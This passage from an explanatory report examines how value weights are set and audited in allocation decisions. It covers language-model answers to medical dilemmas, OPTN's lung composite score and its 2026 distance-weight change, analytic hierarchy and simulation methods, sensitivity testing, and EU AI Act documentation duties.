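The models' choices also varied with who was making the decision. For the three GPT models that Zhao and colleagues analysed in most detail, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high for an individual decision-maker as for a committee, and 3.7 times as high for a medical team. The odds of choosing beneficence rose by similar amounts. The researchers call this pattern an authority bias.

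The apparent effect of the decision-maker may mostly reflect differences between cases. Zhao and colleagues took the decision-maker from the text of each case and did not vary it separately from the other details. Of the answers to cases with a justice option, 324 came from cases decided by committees, 27 from cases decided by medical teams and 6 from cases decided by individuals. Autonomy therefore often competed with justice, the principle the models chose most often, when a committee was deciding, but rarely otherwise. This could account for much of the effect. A better test would change only the decision-maker in a case and keep the rest of the text the same.

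Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer a growth-hormone case as the boy's physician, his insurer and his parents. The medical facts were the same each time, but the model argued from the interests of whichever party it was playing. This shows that the same model can serve different values without retraining, though one example with an old model isn't enough to tell how large the effect usually is.

This gives considerable power to the *operator*, the organisation that deploys the model. Operators write standing instructions that users generally don't see. An instruction like "You review treatment requests for an insurer" contains no price or welfare weight, but it could change both. The hospital in the liver example could measure the change by running its test under several roles. If the model is evenly split at 6 years when it acts for a transplant committee and at 8 years when it acts for the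 older patient's surgeon, the weight on the younger patient's years has dropped from about 1.7 to 1.25.

An auditor therefore has to test the model with the operator's real instructions, and test it again whenever those instructions change. A supplier's results for the model without them are a poor substitute. The results of Chandak and colleagues have the same limitation, because their models always played a physician advising a patient. A physician is supposed to favour their own patient, which is the wrong stance for someone who has to divide a budget.

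It is still unclear how far instructions can change a model's priorities. Chandak and colleagues cite research suggesting that models are hard to steer away from behaviour they learned in training. Assigning a model a role might also change its arguments more than its decisions. A hospital with a published policy should want to steer its software to follow that policy, but steering becomes a problem when the instruction itself sets the policy and the people it affects can't read it.

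### Whether the wording explains the results

Chandak and colleagues reworded the sentences that carried the values in each case and asked three models again. Fewer than 9% of the answers changed, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text. When they reversed the values in those sentences, 23% changed, so rewording alone doesn't seem to explain the changes. They interpret this as a sharp response to values, which it is compared with the response to rewording. But 77% of the answers stayed the same after the reversal. An auditor should read those cases one by one, because the medical facts may have settled some of them either way, but the models could have ignored the values in others.

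The format of the conversation had larger effects. Hosseini and colleagues normally gave a model a whole series of cases in one conversation, as in the human survey. When they asked every question separately, random allocation fell from 83% to 64%, though it was still the most common choice. The models' consistency evidently came in part from their own earlier answers. The name of the third option also made a difference. A smaller set of models chose it 79% of the time when it was called "decide randomly", 74% when it was "flip a coin" and 59% when it was "decline to choose".

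In the other kidney study, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they could see their earlier answers, but put age first when they couldn't. In the 14-pair experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 36% of the pairs when it couldn't see its previous answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro changed none. Whether a model prioritises age may therefore depend on how it is asked.

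One apparent effect is probably an error. Dickerson and colleagues report that most models reversed their answers to the same two questions when the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness, was either lower or higher than usual. A real effect would mean that changing the temperature in either direction made models prefer the heavier drinker in one pair and the patient with fewer dependents in the other, but changed almost none of their other answers. Two swapped rows in the records would produce exactly this pattern.

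The direction of a preference has usually been more consistent across these checks than its size. A test should use the same format as the planned system. For example, if the software will send each patient's case in a separate request, the test should too.

### From test cases to real decisions

A test case states everything relevant in a paragraph and offers two options, whereas a real system reads incomplete records and its users can ask for more information, consult a colleague or find a third option. Forcing a choice could make a model look more decisive than it would be in practice. Chandak and colleagues checked this by removing the instruction to choose, and the models still recommended one of the two options about 99% of the time. However, the cases still listed both options and were written to rule out an obvious compromise.

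None of the four studies observed a model in real use, so it is unknown how well the answers predict decisions there. The homelessness rankings from St. Louis, which used real records, are a reason for caution. Those models were small, but their rankings were so unstable that a tidy set of two-option cases could easily have made them look consistent when they were not. A hospital can get better evidence by running the model on its own past cases without acting on the answers, then inferring weights from those decisions as it would for any other allocation rule. This still doesn't show how staff would use the advice, which they may follow in some cases and overrule in others.

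The models have also changed since the tests:

| Study | Cases | Models | People for comparison | Some of the newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Pairs of kidney patients | 9 | Up to 289 in each experiment | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 208 rare-disease dilemmas | 11 | None | GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Chandak and colleagues | 50 clinical dilemmas | 12 | 25 American physicians | GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 |
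| Hosseini and colleagues | Pairs of patients who differ in past behaviour | 12, in 19 set-ups | An earlier survey | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer flagship models than any in the table. A hospital that buys one can reuse these methods, and in some cases the test questions, but it shouldn't assume the new model has the same priorities. The two kidney studies show the risk, since someone who knew only the older one would have expected models never to leave a decision to chance.

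### Physicians, the public or policy as the standard

Most of these comparisons use human answers as the benchmark, but in the kidney cases it is doubtful that every difference from those answers is a fault in the model. Most people in the survey would have given lower priority to a patient who used to smoke or drink, even if the patient had stopped and had the same prospects as anyone else. Many ethicists would object, and the UK's liver score contains no such penalty. A model that chooses at random in these cases differs from the public, but it may be closer to how health services say they want to behave.

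The physicians' answers also have limits. The 25 who took part were unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through American academic hospitals, and they often disagreed with one another. Their greater knowledge of what a treatment will do doesn't give them special authority over how much a young patient's years should count against an old patient's, particularly when the public is paying.

Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model should reflect the whole spread of human judgment, including disagreement and hesitation. This suits an adviser, which could tell a doctor that colleagues would probably split 18 to 7 and explain both sides, much better than it suits a system that allocates resources itself. If such a system reproduced the split by choosing one option 72% of the time, it would treat identical patients differently without being able to give them a reason. A lottery is fair between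 people with equal claims, but disagreement among physicians doesn't show that the patients' claims are equal.

Larger and more varied human samples would still help. The Human Values Project, an international effort led by Isaac Kohane at Harvard Medical School, aims to measure how people and AI models decide medical cases in which values conflict, and how closely the models can be made to match people's decisions. Kohane also co-wrote two of the four studies, on the 50 dilemmas and on rare diseases, and both have the same aim. The instructions that Zhao and colleagues used to generate their cases mention a planned benchmark of about 10,000 cases for comparing people with AI. Their study has 208 cases and no human answers, but they have begun working with hospital ethics committees to compare the models with experts.

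If an accountable body has adopted a policy, that policy is a better standard than a survey. The auditor can write cases to which the policy gives a definite answer and count how often the model departs from it. For example, under NICE's severity weights, 6 QALYs for patients with a weight of 1.7 count for more than 10 QALYs for patients with no extra weight (10.2 against 10), but 5 QALYs count for less (8.5). A model said to apply those weights should favor the more severely ill patients in the first case and the others in the second. Without a policy, there is no standard for marking answers right or wrong, but a hospital's board can use the test to see which priorities it would adopt by default if it switched the system on.

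## Setting the weights openly

An agency that doesn't want to inherit its weights from old rules or from a language model has to choose them. OPTN, the US organ transplant network, began doing this in 2019 with a project called *continuous distribution*, which aims to replace the categories and distance circles used in allocation with a single points score for each organ. Lung allocation switched in 2023. A public dispute has since arisen over the lung weights, and much of the argument about who may change them is on record.

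### How the composite score works

A *composite allocation score* combines several attributes of a candidate, such as blood type and distance from the donor. For each attribute, a *rating scale* converts the candidate's details into a number from 0 to 1, and a weight sets how many points a rating of 1 is worth:

score = Σ (weight × rating)

The weights add up to 100. The table uses the lung weights that applied until May 2026, from HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. (HRSA, the Health Resources and Services Administration, is the federal agency that oversees OPTN.) The two candidates are made up:

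| Attribute | Weight | Far candidate: rating | Points | Near candidate: rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 25 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 10.0 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 0.6 | 15.0 | 0.6 | 15.0 |
| Hard to match (blood type, antibodies, height) | 15 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| Under 18, or a past living donor | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Placement efficiency (distance) | 10 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
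| Total | 100 | | 38.5 | | 37.5 |

The far candidate comes first by one point, although the old distance circles could have put the near one ahead.

### Turning comparisons into weights

To find out what weights people wanted, OPTN used the *analytic hierarchy process*, a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants see two attributes at a time and say which matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely more important).

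Suppose a participant says that medical urgency is 2 times as important as survival after transplant, that survival is 3 times as important as placement efficiency, and that urgency is 4 times as important as efficiency. Each row of this table compares one attribute with all three:

| | Urgency | Survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 55.8% |
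| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 1.14 | 32.0% |
| Efficiency | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 | 12.2% |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together. Dividing each mean by their total, 3.58, gives the weights. (Saaty's own procedure uses the table's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.)

The participant's answers don't quite fit together. If urgency is worth 2 of survival, and survival is worth 3 of efficiency, urgency should be worth 6 of efficiency, and the participant said 4. To measure the mismatch, an analyst multiplies each number in a row by the weight of the attribute at the top of its column, adds up the results and divides by the row's own weight. Perfectly consistent answers give 3, the number of attributes. These give 3.018, so:

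consistency index = (3.018 − 3) ÷ (3 − 1) = 0.009

Random answers about three attributes have an average index of 0.58. Dividing 0.009 by 0.58 gives a *consistency ratio* of 0.016, well below the usual limit of 0.10.

A second participant gives the same first two answers but then says that efficiency is twice as important as urgency, which makes the three answers circular. The resulting weights are 33% for urgency, 38% for survival and 29% for efficiency. They look like the views of somebody who wants a balance, but the consistency ratio of 0.63 shows that the answers mean very little.

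A participant can pass this check and still end up with weights they didn't intend. The scale converts words into ratios, so someone who calls a preference "strong" is recorded as judging one attribute five times as important as the other. With only two attributes, that would produce weights of 83% and 17%, which would probably surprise many people who say "strong".

### The lung and kidney exercises

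The lung exercise took place in 2020. According to Alcorn, 196 people took part, 44% of them transplant hospital professionals and 31% patients, a category that included recipients' families. They had 16 comparisons to make and spent eight minutes on average, or about 30 seconds on each. The lung committee, which drafts OPTN's lung policy, did the exercise as well. The community column in this table gives six groups of participants equal weight:

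| Attribute | Community, 2020 | Committee, 2020 | Score until May 2026 | Score since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Hard to match | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Past living donor | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

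(Alcorn's report prints 10% for the committee's weight on hard-to-match candidates. That is almost certainly a misprint, because the column would then add up to 91%. The report also says that the committee gave 54% to attributes concerned with equity, which works only if the figure is 19%.)

Every group wanted distance to count for far less than the 81% that analysts had inferred from the old rules, but the groups differed on other factors. Only hospital professionals put medical urgency first. Staff of organ procurement organisations, which recover organs and offer them to hospitals, put past living donors first, while every other group put them last or second to last. The procurement staff, who have to place the organs, also gave placement efficiency more weight than any other group did. When only urgency and survival after transplant were compared, the general public gave urgency 36% of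 the weight and survival 64%, nearly the reverse of the rules then in force.

The 2022 kidney exercise had 431 participants. Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, reports that medical urgency ranked first and placement efficiency last. Hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants, patients 10% and the general public 1%, which is about four people. Larkin also gives results with the six groups weighted equally. Equal weighting stops the professionals from outvoting everyone else, but it makes each member of the public count about 65 times as much as each hospital professional. Four volunteers are also too few to represent the public at any weight. Both reports warn that the exercise was not an opinion poll.

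The participants' comments point to problems that the weights don't show. Some people in the kidney exercise objected to choosing between a child and a patient with excellent expected survival, because a child would normally have excellent expected survival too. If participants favour children partly for that reason, a score with separate weights for age and survival counts expected survival twice. In the lung exercise, one participant rejected the choice between urgency and survival after transplant and said that what mattered was the difference between survival with and without a transplant, which is what the UK's liver score measures.

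As with the 81% figure, the right weight on distance depends on the distances people have in mind. Four days after the kidney exercise opened, the organisers changed their description of a nearby candidate to make clear that the alternative was a very long flight. People who had already answered may have pictured a different distance.

Averages can also hide disagreement. Among both patients and hospital professionals, some people had an extreme preference for urgency and others for survival, but the average leaned only slightly to one side. A moderate weight may be a fair compromise in such a case, even though very few people wanted it.

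### Choosing among simulated results

The committee planned to use the exercise to decide which versions of the score the transplant registry, SRTR, should simulate. A simulation reruns the allocation of past years under a new rule, using real donors and candidates, and estimates who would have received a transplant and who would have died. Valapour and colleagues compared six versions of the lung score using the waiting list for 2018 and 2019. Deaths on the list were 36% to 47% lower than under the old system, and the drop was largest when placement efficiency had a low weight and waiting-list survival a high one.

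The weights OPTN adopted differ from both the community's answers and the committee's. The largest change was to survival after transplant, whose weight rose from 10% in the committee's exercise to 25% in the final score. The attribute also changed from one-year to five-year survival, after at least one participant complained that one year was too short.

The kidney project relied on simulation even more. SRTR's first round of simulations tested extreme policies and its second tested more refined ones, according to HRSA's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution*. Analysts also ran about 50,000 policy simulations and offered the kidney committee a set of policies that each balanced the committee's aims differently.

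When there are many candidate policies, a computer first discards any policy that another one beats on every measure. Suppose policy K leads to 1,000 deaths a year on the waiting list and a median journey of 150 miles for each organ, policy L to 1,020 deaths and 100 miles, and policy M to 1,030 deaths and 140 miles. M is worse than L on both measures, so the computer discards it. The committee then has to decide whether cutting the median journey by 50 miles is worth 20 more deaths a year, which is a much clearer question than whether to give efficiency a weight of 10% or 15%.

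### How the weight on distance rose

OPTN soon used simulation again to change the lung score. HRSA estimated that in 2024 about 15% of lungs went to someone other than the next candidate in the ranking, according to OPTN's summary of the lung committee's meeting on 17 November 2025 (OPTN, 2025). Procurement staff sometimes skip down the list to place an organ before it deteriorates. One member calculated that offering a lung to the first 20 candidates in order could take 11 hours, since a hospital gets an hour to reply at first and then half an hour for each patient.

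HRSA thought that the new score had made this worse by mixing distant hospitals together near the top of the list. The Board, which has the final vote on OPTN's policies, asked the committee for a remedy. The committee looked at three new rating scales for distance, each with a different weight:

| Rating scale for distance | Weight | Hospitals among the first 25 places (then 16) | Median journey | Deaths on the waiting list |
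|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to half the points between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | 18% | 14 | About 100 nautical miles shorter | Stable |
| Falls to a quarter of the points over the same distance | 15% | 14 | About 100 nautical miles shorter | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| Full points for the first 100 nautical miles, then falls to a quarter | 10% | 15 | About 100 nautical miles shorter | Starting to rise |

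Twelve members voted to leave the score unchanged and keep monitoring it. When the vice chair asked for a fallback in case the Board insisted on a change, nine chose the second option and three abstained. Three days later the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2, according to OPTN (2025). The measure took effect in May 2026.

The five extra points for distance came from every other attribute. Relative to medical urgency, distance now counts about 59% more than before (15 ÷ 23.6, compared with 10 ÷ 25). With the same ratings, the two candidates in the first table change places, with the near one scoring 39.9 and the far one 37.5.

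HRSA had a serious reason to act. When staff skip a patient, no published rule supports that decision, and HRSA's data suggested that skipping had affected about 90% of patients on the waiting list. Choosing the weights well does little good if staff don't follow the ranking. But the evidence for an emergency was weak. Skipping had already fallen almost to its pre-2023 level, and HRSA had shown only that it correlated with the new score. Nobody at the meeting could say whether being skipped made a patient more likely to die. An SRTR representative warned that the change might even increase skipping, because hospitals would look for other ways to get lungs for short patients and those with blood type O.

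A 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, found that the 2023 allocation score appeared to have improved access for short candidates and women, though disparities persisted for those with blood type O. A later study, reported in RT Magazine, modelled the new weights and found that patients with type O lose more priority when distance is given more weight.

The public could comment only after the weights had changed. In February 2026 the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, asked when OPTN would invite comments and why it had overridden its own experts. HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) announced that the new weights were in force and that comments were open until 3 July. The measure lapses after 12 months unless the Board adopts it permanently.

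### Whether design settings hide values

In *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, a chapter of *Negotiating Values*, Weimer (2025) argues that simulation turned the weights, which had mainly been statements of value, into design features. Analysts adjusted them with machine learning to find the best predicted combinations of efficiency and equity.

The three lung allocation options gave distance weights ranging from 10% to 18%, yet all shortened the median journey by about the same amount, because their rating scales differed. The 15% that the Board adopted therefore doesn't mean that anyone considers efficiency to be 15% of what matters. To know how much distance counts, a patient has to look at the rating scale and the results as well as the weight.

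Weights were never easy to debate, even apart from Weimer's point that a weight means nothing by itself. Few people can say whether their concern for children amounts to 20% or 26%, but most can understand a choice between fewer deaths and shorter journeys. Simulating the outcomes of different weights therefore lets more people assess the value judgment.

It also introduces new value judgments that are easy to miss, such as which outcomes to measure. If policy M in the earlier example had given hard-to-match patients by far the best chance of a transplant, the computer would still have discarded it, because nobody had put that outcome on the list of outcomes to compare. In September 2023, after two rounds of simulation, OPTN's Board told the kidney and pancreas committees to consider how many donated organs go unused. HRSA records that the committees then had to ask SRTR whether it could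 model this at all. Outcomes that are on the list can also mislead. SRTR's representative told the lung committee that patients who wait longer may survive to transplant but arrive in much worse condition, which a count of waiting-list deaths would not show.

Some values don't correspond to any outcome a simulation can measure. Past living donors, for example, get priority largely because they gave up an organ for someone else. A forecast of deaths cannot show how many points that deserves, so someone has to decide the number directly.

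Simulation is therefore the better way to set weights on attributes that matter because of their effects, provided the public sees several policies and their results before anyone chooses one, and can ask for other outcomes. The lung change met neither condition. The committee compared four options, including no change, but OPTN formally consulted the public on only one of them, which was already in force.

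### Where each organ stands

Lungs are still the only organ with a composite score in use. In July 2025, OPTN (2025) reported that HRSA had told it to pause work on continuous distribution. In November, the Board was still discussing how to restart it for other organs.

| Organ | Position |
|---|---|
| Lung | Composite score since 2023, with emergency weights since May 2026 |
| Kidney and pancreas | Attributes chosen and two rounds of simulation done, but no policy proposal |
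| Liver | Continuous distribution paused in July 2025; a project named "Optimizing Liver Allocation" entered development in January 2026 |
| Heart | Six categories of urgency |

The liver project is exploratory, and OPTN (2026) notes that the vote to develop it did not approve any policy change. For hearts, HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes research on a score that could replace the six categories. In a test on past donors, the candidate the score ranked first had a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% under the present system. Such a score improves the rating for urgency, but OPTN would still have to decide how much urgency should count.

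### Other ways to choose

An agency that cannot afford thousands of simulations, or wants to know which results people prefer, has several other methods:

| Method | Strength | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic hierarchy process | Quick, with a consistency check for each person | Asks about importance in the abstract; attributes overlap | High consistency ratios; comments that defend one attribute by appealing to another |
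| Discrete choice survey | Measures trade-offs between definite amounts | People tire, or look at only one feature | A different answer when the same question returns |
| Citizens' panel | Members hear evidence and explain their reasons | Small, and easy for organisers to steer | A second panel reaches a different conclusion |
| Expert committee | Knows what is feasible and notices side effects | Members' jobs give them a stake in the result | Weights that depart from other groups' in the members' favour |
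| Simple rule | Easy to explain, check and follow | Ignores large differences in benefit | A crowd of people just inside the favoured category |

In a *discrete choice survey*, people read full descriptions of two patients and choose who should get the organ. An analyst then fits a model like the one used to estimate the weights language models put on four ethical principles. This avoids the two main problems in the kidney exercise. Participants don't have to guess the range of distances or life expectancies, because each patient's are specified, and the survey can separate age from survival by including children with poor prospects and adults with good ones. A survey company can also recruit a representative sample. However, people decide in seconds about situations they have never considered, so to check the answers, the survey should repeat some questions and include a pair in which one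 patient has the stronger claim on every feature.

A *citizens' panel* brings together a few dozen people, chosen roughly at random, for several days of evidence and discussion. It suits questions where first reactions are unreliable, such as whether past drinking should count. Panels usually produce principles, such as "give some priority to children", and someone still has to decide whether that means 20 points or some other number. After the discussion, an agency could ask the panel to choose among simulated policies, which would produce a definite answer without anyone having to name a weight.

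All these methods assume that the institution wants a score. In *Local Justice* (1992), the social theorist Jon Elster studied how institutions allocate goods such as kidneys and university places, and burdens such as redundancies. He found that they tend to rely on simple principles, including need, queueing, seniority and lotteries, often in combination, and that they seldom try to maximise one overall quantity.

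There are good reasons to use a queue. It needs no forecast, everyone can see whether staff have followed it, and people who disagree about why it is fair can still agree to use it. The lung score lacked this simplicity, and its ranking took so long to work through that staff regularly bypassed it.

But simple rules also contain value judgments, and these can be harsh. A queue favours people who join early, which disadvantaged Black kidney patients when a biased formula delayed the start of their waiting time. Treating patients with the greatest need first often means poorer survival after transplant. It also encourages doctors to describe their patients as sicker than they are, which is why one participant in the kidney exercise opposed giving medical urgency any weight. Simple rules work best when candidates would benefit about equally or nobody can predict who would benefit more. When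 good predictions exist and the differences in benefit are large, a score could save people who would die under a queue.

### Who may set the values

Elected officials have the strongest claim to set the aims, because voters can hold them accountable, as the British government argued about NICE's threshold. American regulations already set some aims, and they let a candidate's location count only as far as another aim in the regulations requires it. But officials also have other concerns, and HRSA's representative told the lung committee that out-of-sequence allocation exposed the system to legal liability and diverted money from patients to legal costs. That is a legitimate worry for a government, but it is a poor guide to how much a short patient's difficulty in finding a match should count.

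Patients bear the consequences of the result, which can include death, and they know things that others overlook. But they can't easily agree on weights, because moving a point from one attribute to another helps some patients at the expense of others. The 18 organisations behind the February letter could agree on consultation, but they would probably find it harder to agree on how many points a child should get compared with a 60-year-old with emphysema. None of them represents people whom no doctor has referred for a transplant.

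Professionals understand the consequences best. The lung committee, for example, noticed risks to short patients and children that a layperson would probably have missed. This expertise gives them more authority over predictions and rating scales than over the weights, especially since a hospital may gain or lose organs when the weight on distance changes.

The general public supplies the organs and much of the money, and any of its members could need a transplant one day. People who don't yet know whether they will be the candidate near the donor or the one far away are also more likely to be impartial. The usual objection to consulting the public is that people know too little, a problem that a panel or a well-designed survey can reduce but an open website that attracts four members of the public cannot.

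These claims apply to different parts of the decision, so an agency can respect most of them by dividing the work. Elected officials or their appointees would set the aims and legal limits, and professionals would build the rating scales and simulations. Patients would comment on the simulated policies and name any missing outcomes before a representative sample of the public chose among the policies. An accountable board would then take the final vote. Under this arrangement, OPTN's Board could still have raised the weight on distance against its committee's advice, but it would have had to consult patients first and to explain why fewer skipped candidates justified the risk of more deaths on the waiting list.

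## Recording the value choices and testing how much depends on them

A hospital that chose its weights openly can still lose track of them after the staff who set them leave and somebody copies the figures into new software. To prevent this, it needs a written record of every value choice, with the figure in use, its source, country and date, who approved it, which alternatives they rejected, and when the hospital will review it.

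### A specimen record

Suppose a hospital in England has 200 places a year on a treatment programme, and doctors refer 1,000 patients to it. The software predicts how many QALYs each patient would gain, multiplies them by a severity weight and ranks the patients. It leaves out anyone whose treatment would cost more than a fixed amount per weighted QALY. The hospital is imaginary, but the outside figures in its record are real:

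| Value choice | Figure in use | Source, country and date | Approved by | Alternative rejected, and why | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | QALYs | NICE methods manual, England, 2022 | Board, September 2026 | Years of life, because much of the benefit is pain relief | When NICE changes its value set |
| Discount rate | 3.5% a year | NICE methods manual, England, 2022 | Board, September 2026 | 1.5%, to stay consistent with NICE | When NICE changes its rate |
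| Severity weight | 1, 1.2 or 1.7 | NICE methods manual, England, 2022 | Board, after a patients' meeting, September 2026 | Equal weights, which patients opposed | September 2027 |
| Cost limit | £25,000 per weighted QALY | Bottom of NICE's range for new medicines, England, April 2026 | Board, September 2026 | £13,000, an estimate of opportunity cost, because national practice is higher | April 2027 |
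| Past behaviour | No weight | Hospital's own decision, England, 2026 | Board, September 2026 | A penalty for heavy drinking, because records are unreliable | September 2028 |

The last row records a consideration that the hospital deliberately left out. The row for the cost limit shows that the limit has a weak basis, because NICE set that range for new medicines and the hospital uses it to choose between patients. If the record gave only "£25,000, NICE", the limit would look more official than it is.

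The approver named in the record should be a body that can answer for the choice. If the hospital can truthfully enter only "supplier's default setting", it has found a value judgment that nobody at the hospital made.

If the hospital uses a language model, which has no explicit weight to copy into the table, it can enter the weight it measured in tests, along with the model's version, the standing instructions and the test date. It should also keep old versions of the record, because a patient who complains in 2028 about a refusal in 2026 needs to know the weights that applied then.

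### Testing values separately from predictions

A *sensitivity test* changes an input and checks whether the decision changes too. For a prediction, analysts can take the range to test from the data. If a survival estimate has an interval from four to six years, they can rerun the system at both ends and later check patients' records to see which was closer. Patients' records can't show whether a severity weight of 1.4 was right, so analysts have to take the range for a weight from the positions that people actually defend, including the rejected alternatives in the record of value choices.

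Some software draws every uncertain input at random, thousands of times, and reports the average result. This method suits survival estimates but not weights. If half of a board wants a weight of 1 and the other half wants 2, averaging treats the board as if it had chosen about 1.5, but the board should adopt that compromise only by voting for it.

It is usually more helpful to find the *switching value*, the value of a contested input at which the decision changes. Suppose two programmes cost the same. One gives 100 QALYs to better-off patients, and the other gives 80 to the worst off. If *w* is the weight on the worst off, the second programme is better when:

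80 × *w* > 100, or *w* > 1.25

The board members can choose the first programme without settling their differences if their preferred weights run from 1 to 1.2, but they have to settle them if the weights run from 1 to 2, because the choice of programme then depends on which weight they use.

When the costs differ, the calculation has to include opportunity cost. Suppose the second programme costs £300,000 more, and the health service could gain a QALY elsewhere for every £30,000. The extra spending then means 10 fewer QALYs for other patients, and the switching value rises to 110 ÷ 80, or about 1.38. If the patients who lose those 10 QALYs are also among the worst off, the switching value is 100 ÷ 70, or about 1.43.

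The prediction of 80 QALYs may also be wrong. With equal costs again, this table shows which programme wins at two of NICE's severity weights:

| Predicted gain for the worst off | Switching value | Choice at a weight of 1.2 | Choice at a weight of 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 QALYs | 1.43 | Better-off patients | Worst off |
| 80 QALYs | 1.25 | Better-off patients | Worst off |
| 90 QALYs | 1.11 | Worst off | Worst off |

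A better forecast within this range could change the decision at a weight of 1.2 but not at 1.7, so there is no point in paying for one at 1.7. Testing only the predictions or only the values would not reveal this difference.

### Counting the decisions that change

A system that ranks 1,000 patients has too many switching values to list. The hospital can instead rerun last year's cases under each defended setting, keep the predictions fixed, and count how many places go to somebody else. These results for the specimen system are made up:

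| Change from the recorded settings | Places that go to a different patient |
|---|---|
| Discount rate of 1.5% | 6 of 200 |
| Equal weights for severity | 34 of 200 |
| Both changes together | 45 of 200 |

The severity weights matter much more than the discount rate, so the board should spend more time on them. The combined change in the last row has a larger effect than the two single changes added together, so the hospital should test combinations as well as single changes.

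The percentage depends on whether the hospital counts places or patients. The 34 places that go to different patients are 17% of all places, but each one involves a patient who gains and a patient who loses, so 68 of the 1,000 patients (6.8%) get a different decision. A supplier who wanted to play down the effect of the weights could quote the smaller figure. The hospital should report both figures and which groups the 68 patients belong to, because even a small share of patients can come largely from one group.

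Testing only the two ends of a range can also miss people whose results change only in between. A patient with a moderately severe condition might gain a place when the severity weights first rise, then lose it to a sicker patient when they rise further. The count should therefore include everyone whose result changes at any setting in the range. Reporting the total QALYs at each setting also helps. If the totals barely differ, many of the changes may be between patients who were nearly tied.

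### Changing the goal, the information and the capacity together

These tests hold the number of places and the data about each patient fixed, but an agency can often change both. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, treat a programme's goal, its information and its capacity as choices to examine together. For each combination, they calculate the most welfare that the best targeting rule could achieve:

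*V* = highest average of *u*, serving at most a share *α* of the population

Here *u* is the value of serving or not serving a person, and *α* is the programme's capacity. The information available limits which rules are possible. Repeating the calculation for many combinations of information and capacity produces a *welfare surface*, whose height represents welfare. An agency can then add its costs and look for the highest point it can afford. At that point, unless information or capacity has reached its limit, the last dollar spent on information improves welfare as much as the last dollar spent on capacity.

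One of their examples is a hypothetical cash programme in Ethiopia, which they simulated with survey data on 4,694 households. The programme can't measure a household's poverty directly, so it predicts it from a short questionnaire that costs $13 per household. Each grant is $100, and both amounts are adjusted for local prices. In the typical programme they considered, 20% of households answer the questionnaire and 5% get a grant.

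If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, this programme already divides its money well. An extra grant does more good than an extra questionnaire, but costs about eight times as much. As the budget grows, the programme should expand both together.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then changed the goal to a standard formula from development economics:

value of a grant = [(*c* + *b*)^(1 − *ρ*) − *c*^(1 − *ρ*)] ÷ (1 − *ρ*)

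In this formula, *c* is the household's consumption, *b* is the grant, and *ρ* sets how strongly the formula favours poorer households. They used *ρ* = 3, which makes a small grant count for about eight times as much when it goes to a household that consumes half as much. Under this goal, the same programme should pay for more questionnaires and fewer grants, and a new programme should spend much of its early budget on questionnaires. The questionnaires are more useful here because they help distinguish households far below the poverty line from those just below it, a difference that counting poor households ignores.

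A policy document could describe both goals as "helping the poor", but that phrase alone would not give the programme enough information to decide how many questionnaires to buy. The record should therefore state the value of *ρ*, along with the usual range of 2 to 4 for testing.

The best grant size also depends on the budget. Under the second goal, with questionnaires held at 20%, a programme with a small budget does best by giving large grants to few households, and one with a larger budget does best by giving smaller grants to many. The best plan jumps from one to the other at a certain budget, but the jump disappears when the programme can also vary the number of questionnaires. Testing one setting at a time could therefore give misleading advice about when to change strategy.

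The second setting was German employment offices trying to find people at risk of long-term unemployment. Most of the useful information came from people's past dealings with the employment agency, and other records added little. This result applies to finding people at risk. An office that wanted to help whoever would gain most from support might need different data. The method also requires an agency to know what its data collection costs, which many agencies don't track.

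### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to write technical documentation. Under the Act's *Annex IV*, the provider must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", the "relevance of the different parameters", and the main design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them. The provider must also justify its performance metrics, describe changes to the system over time, and include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

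*Essential Services Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes the two kinds of high-risk use that matter most for allocation. The first is judging, for a public authority, whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, and granting or withdrawing them. The second is handling emergency calls, dispatching emergency services and triaging emergency patients.

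In the European Commission's examples, software that decides who is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk. Software that merely identifies people who need preventive care is high-risk only if someone uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. The specimen hospital's ranking would probably be high-risk if the hospital were public and in the EU. Software that helped an agency like NICE choose drugs for the whole population probably would not be, since it doesn't assess individual people.

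A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category under certain conditions, but AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, explains that this exception never covers systems that profile individuals. Predicting a patient's health from personal records probably counts as profiling.

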